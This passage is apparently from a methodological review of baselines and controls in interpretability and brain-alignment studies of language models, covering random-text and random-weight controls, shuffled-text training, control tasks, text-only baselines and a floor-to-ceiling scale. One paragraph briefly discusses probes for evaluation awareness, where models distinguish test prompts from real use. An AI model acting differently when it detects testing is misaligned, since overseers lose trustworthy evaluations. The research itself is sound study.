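content delta = shift_few − shift_random

where each h is the model's representation at the point where it gives its answer, and cos is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. For Llama 3.3 70B, the subtraction is

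0.319 − 0.252 = 0.067

so random text reproduced 79% of the shift. For Granite 8B it is 0.610 − 0.087 = 0.523, and random text reproduced only 14%. Ovcharov's abstract puts the share due to length at 40% to 79%, but in the published table only three of the twelve models fall in that range.

The main test was whether these shifts predict how much demonstrations improve accuracy at sorting Ukrainian news by topic. Two models failed to give valid answers, which left ten. The improvement had a correlation of +0.20 with the raw shift (p = 0.59) and a Spearman correlation of +0.648 with content delta (p = 0.043). On a second task, predicting the outcomes of court cases, the correlation for content delta was +0.588 (p = 0.074).

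Ovcharov calls this a reversal, which is true only relative to the distortion hypothesis's prediction of a negative correlation. The observed correlation was positive both before and after subtracting the random-text shift.

The increase in correlation also depends on one model, Llama. Spearman's correlation, calculated from the published figures for both measures, is about 0.42 before the control and 0.65 after. Llama drops from the fifth-largest shift to the smallest content delta, while the other nine models stay in the same order. Without Llama, both correlations are about 0.52. The approximate 95% interval for the final correlation runs from 0.03 to 0.91, and it treats the ten models as independent even though three belong to the Qwen3 family.

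Ovcharov acknowledges that the sample is small and calls the correlation suggestive. As a robustness check, Ovcharov leaves out Granite and reports that the correlation falls to 0.50, but the published figures give about 0.87. The experiment is reasonable evidence that prompt length can dominate the shift in some models, but weak evidence that a larger content delta goes with greater benefit.

An additional test on Llama blocked attention from the final token to the demonstrations. Accuracy rose from 55.9% to 59.3%, compared with 58.3% without demonstrations. On 204 questions, that is seven more correct answers than with the demonstrations visible and two more than without any. Ovcharov ran this model in a compressed 4-bit form, so compression could have contributed to its unusual behaviour.

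Subtracting the random-text shift from the total shift is only a rough way to isolate content, because cosine distances aren't additive. Suppose random text turns the representation by 20 degrees, a shift of 0.06, and content also turns it by 20 degrees. If both turns are in the same direction, the total shift is 0.23 and the content delta is 0.17. If content turns the representation back, the total shift is 0 and the content delta is −0.06, even though content has moved the representation equally far in both cases.

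Ovcharov doesn't specify how the random tokens were chosen, but notes that they differ from demonstrations in frequency and grammar as well as content. Ovcharov suggests using shuffled demonstrations and demonstrations with wrong answers, which would be closer comparisons. In brain research, *Heterogeneous Neural Predictivity from Language Models During Naturalistic Comprehension* (2026) lists a related control, a "sentence reset", meant to separate the benefit of a long context from that of the nearby words.

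### Comparing predictions with the world

Some claims are about a model's predictions rather than its internal states. To test such a claim, a researcher might give a model the prompt "The average January temperature in Oslo, in degrees Celsius, is" and average the possible answers, weighted by their probabilities. Repeating this for many cities would show whether the predictions follow real temperatures.

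Replacing the city name with random text would show which temperatures the model tends to give by default. Replacing everything except the city name would show whether the name alone is enough to produce suitable numbers. If warm cities still received higher numbers in the second test, the result would reflect an association between names and numbers that doesn't require the model to process the question.

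Maiorca and colleagues compare models with one another, but two models can make nearly identical predictions and both be wrong. Ovcharov relates internal shifts to accuracy. Neither study compares next-token probabilities with measured quantities. Studies that do, and that use random or shuffled text as a control, are hard to find, although some may exist.

### A low bar

Random tokens are so unusual that almost any structured text will score higher. In the Pythia group, shuffled words recovered about half the difference between random tokens and real text, despite having no grammar. In the brain study by Kauf and colleagues, a handful of function words like "the" and "of" scored twice as high as random words.

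If a real caption scores higher than random tokens, the reason may be its ordinary vocabulary, familiar word pairs or fluent grammar. "A silver table jumps under a green sea" is a harder comparison because it has the original caption's grammar and function words. But tables don't jump, and that strangeness could lower its score. A fluent, unrelated passage of the same length avoids the strangeness but changes the grammar as well as the content.

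## Random-weight models and models trained on shuffled text

In 2009, Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis of the time, which tested every voxel without correcting for the number of tests, found voxels that significantly predicted the emotional situations. At a 5% threshold, about 500 of 10,000 voxels of pure noise will look significant.

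*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) applies the lesson to neural networks, replacing the fish with a random-weight model, which has the same architecture as the model under study but has not been trained. The paper fed 300 film-review sentences to a random-weight version of BERT, a 2018 language model that reads text in both directions. Some directions in the network's vectors correlated with whether the review was positive, and a probe predicted the sentiment better than chance.

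The comparison with the salmon is not exact. The salmon took in nothing from the photographs, so correcting for multiple tests removes the whole effect. An untrained network's output does contain some information about the text it receives, and the correction cannot remove that information.

### What an untrained network passes on

Even an untrained network gives each word its own fixed vector, so sentences that share words have similar average vectors. For two ten-word sentences with three words in common, the cosine similarity between these averages is about 0.3. Random layers distort this pattern but don't erase it.

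A linear probe can exploit the same property. If h is the average of a sentence's n token vectors vᵢ, then

w · h = (1/n) Σᵢ w · vᵢ

so the probe in effect gives each word a score and averages the scores. Fitting the probe to labelled reviews pushes the score of "awful" down and that of "superb" up. The network has learned nothing about either word. It only has to keep them distinct.

Word identity also affects results in brain studies. *Neural Language Models are not Born Equal to Fit Brain Data* (Pasquiou, Lakretz and colleagues, 2022) compared four kinds of model with brain scans of people listening to an audiobook. All four explained a significant amount of the signal even when untrained, because the brain responds similarly each time the same word occurs. Training improved the scores in the same brain regions for every architecture. In the datasets that Hadidi and colleagues examined,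 sentence position and word rate explained nearly everything that an untrained GPT-2 predicted.

### Re-initialising the network and repeating the analysis

If an untrained network can beat guessing, then guessing is the wrong baseline for a claim about training. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* sets out a test that uses untrained networks instead:

1. Run the whole analysis on the trained model and record the result. For a probe, this could be its accuracy on held-out sentences.
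2. Replace the model's weights with new random ones, as at the start of training.
3. Run the whole analysis again on this network, including fitting a new probe, and record the result.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are B random-weight results.
5. Compute the p-value and the effect size.

The p-value is calculated as for a pairing shuffle, with the random-weight results in place of the shuffled scores. The effect size measures how far the trained model scores above the random-weight models, often as the difference from their mean divided by their standard deviation. Suppose a probe reaches 80% on the trained model, and 100 random-weight models average 70% with a standard deviation of 4 points. The effect size is then 10/4 = 2.5. If one of the 100 reaches 80%, p is (1 + 1)/(100 + 1), or about 0.02.

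The false-alarm rate is correct for any number of random networks, B, but the smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1). Twenty random networks give a minimum of 1/21, or 0.048, which is enough for a single test at the 0.05 level. A researcher who tests 12 layers separately has to correct for multiple comparisons, because each extra test adds another chance of a false alarm, as the dead-salmon brain-scan study showed. With the Bonferroni correction, p must reach 0.05/12, which takes at least 239 random networks.

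The sentiment experiment used BERT, 1,000 film-review sentences and 100 random re-initialisations of the model. Probes on every layer of the trained model did much better than random guessing, but no layer's results were statistically distinguishable from those of the random-weight models. Probe accuracy on this task therefore gives no evidence that BERT learned about sentiment in training.

It isn't good evidence of the opposite either. The advantage over random weights grew steadily in the later layers, which suggests that training added something. The probe also had to fit 768 weights from about 900 training sentences, so it probably overfitted, which would make a real difference harder to detect.

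A second experiment probed for parts of speech, such as noun or verb. Accuracy peaked in the middle layers, and only those layers beat the random-weight models. The other layers also contain information about parts of speech, but much of it comes from the identity of the word, since "the" is a determiner in any sentence. Comparing against random-weight models separates what the trained layers add from what was already in the input.

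### Stories, code and random weights

If a trained model scores higher than a random-weight one, the difference could come from learning language or from training of any kind. Parra (2026), in *Language, Not Code Abstraction*, separated the two by training 25 copies of GPT-2 small. Five learned from TinyStories, a collection of simple English stories, and five from Python code. The other fifteen learned from C functions, or from the same functions in assembly or in machine code written as text. Three random-weight models served as the reference, and all 28 models used the same tokenizer.

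Parra predicted brain recordings from each of the 12 layers and averaged the correlations over layers, which avoids choosing the best layer afterwards. Three of the four datasets have appeared before, including a 243-sentence part of Pereira2018. The fourth, Tuckute2024, contains the average response of five people's language areas to 1,000 short sentences.

| Dataset | Random weights | Code | Stories |
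|---|---|---|---|
| Pereira2018 (243 sentences) | 0.064 | 0.069 | 0.122 |
| Tuckute2024 | 0.274 | 0.266 | 0.325 |
| Blank2014 | 0.040 | 0.049 | 0.054 |
| Fedorenko2016 | 0.175 | 0.170 | 0.170 |

Models trained on stories had correlations about 0.05 higher than code-trained and random-weight models on the first two datasets, but no higher on Fedorenko2016. The code-trained models stayed within 0.01 of the random-weight models on every dataset, so training alone does little for the score. A brain score is also hard to interpret on its own, because an untrained network scores 0.274 on Tuckute2024, compared with 0.325 for the story-trained models.

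On Pereira2018 and Tuckute2024, the advantage over code is statistically significant, but the advantage over random weights is not (corrected p = 0.145 on both). Parra corrected for twelve comparisons with Holm's method, which requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.05/12, the next below 0.05/11, and so on.

The main reason is that three random initialisations give a poor estimate of how much random-weight networks vary. On Pereira2018, the 95% interval therefore extends nearly four standard errors on each side, compared with about two in a large sample, and runs from 0.022 to 0.092. The small number of networks also limits a test based only on ranks. All five story models beat all three random ones on both datasets, but there are only 56 ways to choose which three of eight networks come last, so the lowest possible two-sided p is 2/56, or 0.036. With six random networks, the minimum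 would have been 0.004, low enough to pass once the two comparisons with code had passed. Random-weight models need no training, so this weakness was avoidable.

The comparison with code is limited for a different reason, which is that all the networks were tested on English sentences, and English is unfamiliar to a model trained on machine code. This should affect the Python and C models less, because their training corpora contain at least 98% of the different words in Pereira2018, yet their scores were close to those of models with random weights. The amount of training also varied, from almost seven passes through the data for the Python models to about a third of one pass for the assembly models.

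Parra also compared the networks with each other using CKA on the Pereira2018 sentences. In layers 4 to 11, counting from 0, two random-weight models scored 0.67 with each other. A shuffled pairing would give roughly 0.3 for vectors like theirs, so most of this agreement is real and comes from their shared input. Story models scored 0.90 with each other. Machine-code models scored 0.86 with each other but predicted brain activity no better than random-weight models, so two trained models can agree closely without having learned anything that matches the brain.

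*Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* used protein sequences as the unrelated training data. Three models trained on them had brain scores of at most 0.03, while the weakest text-trained model scored 0.23. This gap is hard to compare with Parra's because protein models usually have tokens for amino acids, so they may lose the identity of English words, which Parra's shared tokenizer preserves.

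Some researchers train a model directly to match brain recordings. A suitable control is to train it to match shuffled or random recordings instead. In *The Score Is Not the Structure* (2026), this control raised the alignment score from 0.095 to 0.31, and using the real recordings added only another 0.028. Most of the increase therefore came from training towards any target with the same general form as the recordings.

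### Training on shuffled text

Scrambling a normal model's input gives it text unlike what it was trained on. Training a new model on scrambled text avoids this problem and instead tests whether a model needs word order to learn what it knows.

In the best-known experiment, *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021) trained versions of RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, on books and Wikipedia with the words of each sentence in random order. They trained other versions on text shuffled in chunks of up to four words, on words sampled according to their frequency, or on normal text but without position vectors. They then fine-tuned every model on ordinary sentences for a range of tasks.

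The table includes three of the tasks. In QNLI, the task is to determine whether a passage answers a question; in MNLI, whether one sentence follows from another; and in PAWS, whether two sentences with nearly the same words mean the same thing.

| Initial training | QNLI | MNLI | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal text | 92% | 86% | 94% |
| Shuffled four-word chunks | 92% | 84% | 94% |
| Shuffled words | 89% | 83% | 90% |
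| Words drawn by frequency | 67% | 72% | 59% |
| Normal text, no position vectors | 78% | 63% | 57% |
| None (random weights) | 62% | 66% | 57% |

Shuffling the words within sentences lowered accuracy by only 3.3 points on average across the tasks that used accuracy. Drawing words at random according to their frequency, which also destroys information about which words occur together, lowered it by about 18 points. Sinha and colleagues conclude that these models succeed mainly because they learn which words occur together.

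Fine-tuning complicates that conclusion because it trains the models on sentences in their normal order. When Sinha and colleagues shuffled the fine-tuning sentences too, accuracy fell noticeably on most tasks. Without fine-tuning, the difference between the models was much larger. The normal model chose correctly between a singular and a plural verb 91% of the time and the shuffled-word model 59%, compared with 50% for guessing.

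One of their probes, which predicted which word in a sentence each word depends on, had the same problem. It reached 80% with the normal model, 69% with the shuffled-word model and 74% with the model trained on words drawn at random by frequency. Those randomly drawn words had no grammar, so the probe must have learned much of the task from its own training examples.

### How order survives shuffling

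In *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*, Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022) found three ways in which a shuffled corpus retains some of its original word order.

The tokenizer is the largest source of word-order information left in shuffled text. Sinha and colleagues shuffled whole words before splitting them into tokens, so the pieces of a long word stayed together in the right order. A model can learn from these pieces that neighbouring positions matter.

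Short sentences also keep some of their original word pairs by chance. In a fully random shuffle of n words, each pair of neighbouring words stays together in the original order with probability 1/n, which is 25% for four words and 4% for 25 words.

Sentence length is the least obvious source. Some words are typical of short sentences, such as "thank" in "thank you", so the words in a sentence help indicate where it ends. Ravishankar and colleagues tested this with small models trained on randomly drawn words. The position vectors showed a pattern only when short and long sentences had different word frequencies.

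To show that the shuffled models retained order, researchers fitted probes that predicted a word's position from its vector. R² was 0.68 for the normal model, 0.60 for the shuffled-word model and 0.03 for the model without position vectors. A random-weight model with position vectors is also needed as a control, because any network that adds a distinct vector at each position might score well, whatever it learned from its corpus.

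Harder tasks provide better evidence that word order matters. In WinoGrande, a model must work out whom a pronoun refers to, in sentences chosen so that word associations don't reveal the answer. Accuracy was 63% for the normal model, 56% for the shuffled-word model and 53% for the model without position vectors. On a group of tasks that depend on context, the shuffled-word model scored an average of 8.1 points lower than the normal model, compared with 1.75 points lower on two easier tasks.

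Results were less clear on a test of world knowledge. *Word Order and World Knowledge* (2024) tested these models on analogies and found only slight differences between normal and shuffled training, with some models trained on shuffled text doing better. The difference was also slight for a model trained on text shuffled across the whole corpus, which leaves the words in a sentence unrelated to one another. That model could hardly have learned facts about the world from its text, so the test probably also measures something else.

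### Random shuffles, fixed shuffles and recent models

Several recent studies use a fixed shuffle, which reorders every sentence of a given length in the same way. *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (2025), which trained GPT-2 models on altered versions of nine languages, gives an example in which "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" becomes "Sleep ideas colorless furiously green". The same shuffle would turn "Small brown dogs bark loudly" into "Bark dogs small loudly brown".

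A random shuffle makes text less predictable, even for a perfect model. If a sentence has three different words in random order, there are six possible orders, which adds 2.6 bits of uncertainty. A fixed shuffle adds almost none, because a model that learns the rule can undo it. A fixed shuffle is therefore a poor way to remove word-order information, since it makes the text harder to learn from but keeps that information.

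Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show the difference clearly in *Scaling Makes It Possible*. They fine-tuned models of various sizes on shuffled text and measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing among at each step. The table gives the increase in perplexity over normal text.

| Model | Fixed shuffle | Random shuffle |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 0.1 billion parameters | 58% | 84% |
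| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 37% | 92% |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 22% | 34% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 17% | 39% |

Jia and colleagues attribute the growing gap for random shuffles to the loss of meaning, since larger models are better at using meaning. A simpler explanation is that larger models are better at predicting normal text, while no model can predict a random order. Their Llama and Qwen models had also already been trained on enormous amounts of normal text, so the results don't show what a large model would learn from shuffled text alone.

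Mayer Martins, Jumelet and colleagues (2026), in *Vocabulary Shapes Cross-Lingual Variation of Word-Order Learnability in Language Models*, avoided this by training small models from scratch on speeches in ten European languages. They used fixed shuffles of whole words and varied their strength with one number, θ:

P(π) ∝ exp(−θ d)

where P(π) is the probability of choosing the order π, and d is the number of swaps of neighbouring words needed to restore the original. "Robot the paints cat the" is two swaps from "the robot paints the cat", so at θ = 1 it is e⁻², or 0.14, times as likely as the original order. At θ = 0, all orders are equally likely.

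The text became harder to predict as the order became more irregular, but reversing whole sentences had little effect. Shuffling pieces of words did more damage than shuffling whole words, particularly in languages such as Finnish, whose words tend to be split into many pieces. Shuffling pieces destroys words as well as their order, so whole words are the better unit for isolating word order, even though shuffling them preserves the order of the pieces inside each word, as Ravishankar and colleagues showed.

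Most of these studies measure prediction or task accuracy, but Parra also tested alignment with the brain, training further GPT-2 models on four versions of TinyStories: intact, with the words of each sentence shuffled, with each content word replaced by a random one of the same grammatical type, and with both changes. On Pereira2018, training on the intact version gave an alignment score of 0.107, and training on the version with both changes gave 0.096. Neither change alone caused a statistically detectable drop.

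This weakens the case that story training helps because models learn what sentences mean. The doubly altered stories make no sense, but they keep their function words, sentence lengths and word frequencies. With three models per version, the experiment could easily have missed a small effect. It also used a different average over three layers, so its scores can't be compared directly with the 0.064 for random weights.

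### Which version answers which question

| Version of the model | What it keeps | Question |
|---|---|---|
| All weights random | Architecture, tokenizer, input text | Did training add anything? |
| Word vectors kept, layers random | Learned word vectors | Did training the layers add anything? |
| Input to the first layer | Learned word vectors, without processing | Do the layers improve on their input? |
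| Partly trained checkpoint | What the model had learned by then | When did the match appear? |
| Trained on code or proteins | Training itself | Does the match require language? |
| Trained on shuffled sentences | Which words occur together | Did learning require word order? |
| Trained on words drawn by frequency | Word frequencies | Did learning require words in company? |

The second and third versions are easy to confuse, and they can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose a probe scores 0.60 on the input to the first layer, 0.50 after random layers and 0.55 after trained ones. Training improved the layers, because 0.55 is higher than 0.50, but the trained layers still made the property harder to read than it was in their input. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* kept the word vectors and randomised the layers when it probed for the locations of places.

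A low score for a network built from parts of different models may mean that the parts are incompatible, even if each contains useful information. Parra put all twelve layers of a story-trained model on top of the word vectors of four code models. In layer 9, the score was near 0.07 for three of them and below zero for the fourth, compared with 0.114 in the original story model. Copying the story model's word and position vectors along with its first four layers was enough to restore the score.

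Checkpoints saved during training avoid that problem because each is a working network. They can also show which ability develops at the same time as the match, as in the Pythia run that Maiorca and colleagues followed. But this evidence is only a correlation over time, and many abilities improve together early in training.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also lists randomly rotating the vectors as a control that takes little compute. Rotation mixes the entries of a vector, so it can test claims about individual entries, but not CKA or nearest-neighbour scores, which it leaves unchanged.

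## Baselines computed from the text alone

A probe can outperform a noise baseline using only the identity of the words or the length of the sentence. A stricter test compares the probe with a predictor that uses simple features of the same text and no language model. Some well-known probing results look much weaker in this comparison, while others remain strong.

### Random labels and selectivity

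A probe can learn much of a task from its own training examples. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced a way to measure this. For part-of-speech tagging, Hewitt and Liang gave each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random and kept that tag for every occurrence, so "dog" might always count as a verb and "run" as a determiner. These labels have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can learn them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. The paper's measure, selectivity, is the probe's accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

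They tested ELMo, a 2018 language model with two layers that process context.

| Representation | Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo, first layer | Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo, first layer | One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| ELMo, second layer | Linear | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |
| Untrained network | Linear | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |

Adding a hidden layer to the probe raised its score by 0.1 points on the real tags and 21.6 points on the random ones, so the layer mainly added capacity to memorise.

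ELMo also differs more from an untrained network in selectivity than in accuracy on the real tags. Its second layer scored only 0.3 points higher than that network on the real tags, but about 10 points lower on random tags, so individual words were harder to recognise from its vectors. Hewitt and Liang infer that the probe must have relied on something other than word identity that the layer had acquired in training.

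High selectivity doesn't require any processing of context, though. Static embeddings place nouns near other nouns, so a probe can learn real tags from these embeddings more easily than random tags. A researcher therefore has to test the words alone to find out how much they predict.

### Random vectors and random directions

Another common control keeps the true labels and replaces the representations with random vectors. Cao, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models*, did this for probes that predict how two nouns are related, such as whether one is a kind of the other. A probe trained on random vectors can learn only how common each label is, so they subtracted its score from the real probe's. They also kept the words in the test pairs out of the training set, which is a stronger safeguard because the probe can't score higher by memorising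 words.

A random-vector control can score lower than giving the same answer every time. Bei, Chun and colleagues (2026), in *Do BERT Embeddings Encode Narrative Dimensions?*, labelled 5,088 words and short phrases from *Pride and Prejudice* as character, time, space, causality or other. A linear probe reached 94% on BERT's vectors and 47% on random ones. But 70.1% of the items were labelled "other", so always answering "other" would have scored 23 points higher than the probe on random vectors. The control probably scored lower because the training procedure gave extra weight to rare labels, which encouraged the probe to guess them.

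The words alone could explain much of BERT's remaining advantage. "He" and "Mr. Bennet" refer to characters, and each of the 25 examples of causality uses one of seven words, such as "because" and "therefore". Bei and colleagues acknowledge that the study still needs a baseline that uses only parts of speech.

Random directions are an even weaker control. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) used them to check a probe that distinguishes test prompts from real conversations. The score was the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen item of one kind scores higher than a randomly chosen item of the other. Random directions averaged about 0.5, which is chance, but they would do so however different the two sets were, because reversing a direction turns an AUC of 0.8 into 0.2, and both directions are equally likely. Only the spread around 0.5 is informative, and it was narrow,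 so a typical direction doesn't separate the sets. But the prompts and the conversations came from different datasets, and a classifier that only counted words might also have separated them.

*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) used three controls. Shuffling the training labels checks whether the probe could succeed without any link between vectors and labels. Compressing each vector into 64 random mixtures of its entries measures how much information remains after compression. Only the third control, a classifier given short character sequences from the text, measures how well the labels can be predicted from the text without the model.

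### Building a text baseline

A text baseline is usually the same kind of classifier as the probe, with text features in place of the model's vectors. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) built four such classifiers for comparison with a probe that detects unsafe prompts, using single words, single words plus adjacent pairs, sequences of three to five characters, and prompt length. It took the strongest, the character sequences, as the baseline, which is sensible because a weaker one would make the probe look better.

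Test items with misleading wording make the comparison more informative. *Structured but Silent* (2026) trained probes to predict which capabilities a request calls for. On ordinary requests, the probe on Llama 3.1 8B was fully correct 94% of the time and the best text classifier 86%. On 220 requests with misleading wording, the probe was fully correct 60% of the time and the classifier 39%. The probe may also have relied on some of the misleading cues, since its accuracy fell by 34 points, but its lead over the classifier grew from 8 points to 22.

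Results can also differ between properties in one study. *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026) probed for the operations that models perform in written reasoning. The probes beat text classifiers overall, but the classifiers were slightly better at detecting decomposition (splitting a problem into parts), which models tend to introduce with stock phrases.

A text baseline measures the information in the text and complements a random-label control, which measures how much the probe can memorise. *Excess Separability* (2026), which looks for signs that a model saw test questions during training, requires both.

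### Floor, ceiling and headroom

A lead of 0.05 is small over a baseline of 0.50 and large over one of 0.94. In a preprint from October 2026, Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes a scale that takes this into account:

U = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is the best score possible from a chosen set of simple features, O. The ceiling is the best score possible from the full input, I. For R², they are

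floor = 1 − E[Var(T | O)] / Var(T)

ceiling = 1 − E[Var(T | I)] / Var(T)

where T is the target, Var(T) is its variance, and Var(T | O) is the variance that remains once O is known. The distance between floor and ceiling is the headroom, and U is the share of it that the probe recovers. A probe that only matches the floor gets 0, one that reaches the ceiling gets 1, and one below the floor gets a negative number.

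Garg tested the scale on small transformers trained to combine the results of several scientific studies, a task for which the floor and ceiling can be calculated exactly. When the studies became noisier, the network still recovered about the same share of the information left in the data. The probe's R² for the total weight of the evidence fell from 0.64 to 0.40, which alone could suggest that the representation had deteriorated, but the ceiling also fell from 0.82 to 0.47 and the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09. U therefore went from 0.63/0.81 = 0.78 to about 0.82.

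For published studies of language models, the floor comes from classifiers trained on features of the text, using the same training examples as the original probe. Nobody can calculate the ceiling for most of these tasks, so Garg sets it to 1. By this measure, probes that predict where places are do well at the scale of the world. The table covers three other published claims, using accuracy instead of R².

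| Target | Floor | Probe | U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Othello board in black and white, linear probe | 0.80 | 0.74 | −0.30 |
| Othello board in black and white, nonlinear probe | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| Othello board relative to the player, linear probe | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Truth of translations, after training on numbers | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| User's age | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.11 |
| User's gender | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.27 |
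| User's education | 0.97 | 0.96 | −0.24 |

### The Othello board

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. A new disc flips any of the opponent's discs that it traps in a line, so a square can change colour many times. In 2022, Li and colleagues trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves. They used probes to read the state of the board from the transformer's vectors, and took this as evidence that it had developed a model of the game's world.

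Much of the board is predictable without working out any flips. For each square, Garg's floor uses whether anyone has played there, which player did, and how many moves ago. These features give the right answer 80% of the time. A linear probe for black, white or empty is right 74% of the time, so

U = (0.74 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) = −0.06/0.20 = −0.30

The linear probe's accuracy is therefore no evidence that the network computes flips. The original linear probes, trained on more positions, reached 0.76 to 0.79, which is also below the floor.

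Part of the deficit arises because this floor uses a more flexible classifier than the probe. When both use linear classifiers, the floor is 0.76 and U is −0.07. The network's vectors could still contain new information despite a score below the floor, if the network had discarded some of the simple features and computed something else. Garg checked this with conditional probing, which trains one probe on the simple features and another on those features plus the network's vectors. Adding the vectors lowered accuracy by 0.001, so they contributed nothing that a linear probe could use.

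The result reverses when the labels change. In 2023, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg labelled each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. A linear probe for these labels recovers 92% of the headroom. Anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert one labelling into the other, but the conversion isn't linear, because the player about to move is black on one turn and white on the next. The network does represent the outcome of the flips, but not in a form that the linear probe for black and white could detect.

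### True statements and users' attributes

Marks and Tegmark reported in 2023 that language models use a single direction to represent whether a statement is true. Garg's baseline for their datasets is a classifier that sees only the words and character sequences of each statement. It scores close to chance on most of the datasets, but reaches 0.99 on statements that one number is larger than another and 0.97 on statements that one is smaller. In the invented example "Ninety-one is larger than fifty-six", the word "ninety" alone makes the statement likely to be true, so a probe trained and tested on such statements could succeed without representing truth.

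Testing on a different dataset removes that shortcut. After training on both kinds of number statement, the text classifier scored 0.49 on Spanish–English translations, while the published probes scored 0.97. This is good evidence that the probes use more than wording, but true statements may share other properties across datasets, such as being easier to predict.

Probes transferred less well when the training data contained only one kind of statement. Those trained on "larger than" and tested on "smaller than" scored 0.07 for the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 and 0.55 for the 70-billion-parameter one. The text classifier scored 0.00 because every cue it had learned now predicted the wrong label. The smaller model's probe seems to have learned much the same cues. The positive result on truth therefore depends on training sets in which such cues cancel out.

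The results for user attributes are much less favourable to the original claim. In 2024, Chen and colleagues trained probes to read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the vectors of Llama-2-Chat, with accuracies of 0.94 to 0.98. A classifier trained on the text alone reaches 0.92 to 0.98. Language models generated the training conversations by playing users with a given attribute, so the text was meant to reflect that attribute. Some of the cues are also specific to the style of the model that wrote the conversations. When Garg trained the text classifier on conversations by GPT-3.5 and tested it on conversations by Llama-2-Chat, accuracy fell to between 0.76 and 0.90.

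The values of U for these attributes are not very meaningful because, with a headroom of 0.03, a difference of one percentage point moves U by a third. Garg therefore compares the raw scores and concludes that they neither establish nor rule out an internal model of the user.

### Static embeddings as the floor: pain and emotion

Garg's text classifiers learn only from the labelled examples, while static embeddings add word associations learned from billions of words of other text. In another preprint, *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) reran published analyses with averaged static embeddings in place of the language models' vectors. The static embeddings recovered a good part of the signal for places and dates, and also for pain and emotion, where no one had tried such a control.

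In the pain study, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) used 200 short first-person descriptions, such as "The knife slices into my finger. I feel:". Half described physical, psychological, social, moral or cognitive pain. The other half, the controls, described fear, other negative emotions, bad events in the world, neutral situations or painless bodily sensations. The researchers computed a "pain direction" by subtracting the average vector of the controls from the average vector of the pain descriptions, after removing the main ways in which the controls differ from one another. They then tested whether held-out pain descriptions lay further along that direction than held-out controls.

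| Representation | AUC |
|---|---|
| Keyword counts | 0.73 |
| GloVe | 0.85 |
| Word2Vec | 0.87 |
| fastText | 0.88 |
| 25 language models | 0.91–1.00 |

The weakest language model closes about a quarter of the gap between fastText's score and a perfect score of 1, and the strongest closes nearly all of it. These fractions are somewhat inflated because each language model's score comes from its best layer. The difference between static embeddings and language models is clearer for sentences about intense positive experiences. Static embeddings separate pain from these with an AUC of only 0.66 to 0.71, while the study reports a separation in every language model.

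The researchers had also argued that the direction was specific to pain, because it hardly overlapped with the direction for fear (the average cosine was 0.12). However, the controls included fear sentences, so subtracting them had removed most of the overlap. When the researchers subtracted only neutral sentences, the cosine rose to 0.58. Static embeddings gave the same pattern, with cosines near zero by the first method and between 0.54 and 0.61 by the second. The low overlap therefore results from how the researchers built the direction and is not evidence of a special representation of pain.

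In the emotion study, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters feeling one of 171 emotions, without using the word for the emotion or any direct synonym. They wanted to find directions for the emotions rather than the words for them. The original stories are not public, so Barenholtz used 709 stories from an independent replication, in which a smaller model followed the same instructions for 12 emotions.

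On topics kept out of training, static embeddings separated each emotion from the other eleven with an average AUC of 0.84 to 0.88. They picked the right emotion 41% to 51% of the time, compared with 11% for always choosing the most common one. There is no Claude score on these stories, so the result tests the precaution but doesn't measure Claude's advantage.

Banning an emotion word from a story doesn't remove the words that usually appear near it. One of the original examples of desperation is a man who faces arrest, has lost his job and has been left by his wife. The story can be linked to desperation without the word "desperate", because "arrest" and "job" appear near that word often enough in other texts. Barenholtz tested this by building directions from the static vectors of the emotion words, without any stories. These directions still reached an AUC of 0.75 to 0.80.

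The result was similar for text written by people. On Reddit comments labelled with 27 emotions, static embeddings had an AUC of 0.79 to 0.82. Removing every comment that contained any of 244 emotion words lowered the AUC by only about 0.01.

Researchers can use static embeddings as a baseline for alignment scores too. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) found much higher CKA scores between language models than between language models and Word2Vec or GloVe. Some of that gap could come from CKA's bias towards wide systems, since static embeddings are usually much narrower than language models. The study's other control avoids this problem by giving the same language models words in scrambled contexts. Alignment was still higher with real contexts, especially in deeper layers.

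### How the choice of floor and ceiling affects the result

The same probe can look good or bad depending on the baseline chosen for comparison. Garg calculated three baselines for the Othello board, each using more features than the last. The linear probe's accuracy is the same in all three comparisons.

| Features in the floor | Floor | U of the linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Move number and position of the square | 0.62 | 0.33 |
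| The same, plus details of recent moves | 0.66 | 0.24 |
| The same, plus who placed each disc and when | 0.80 | −0.30 |

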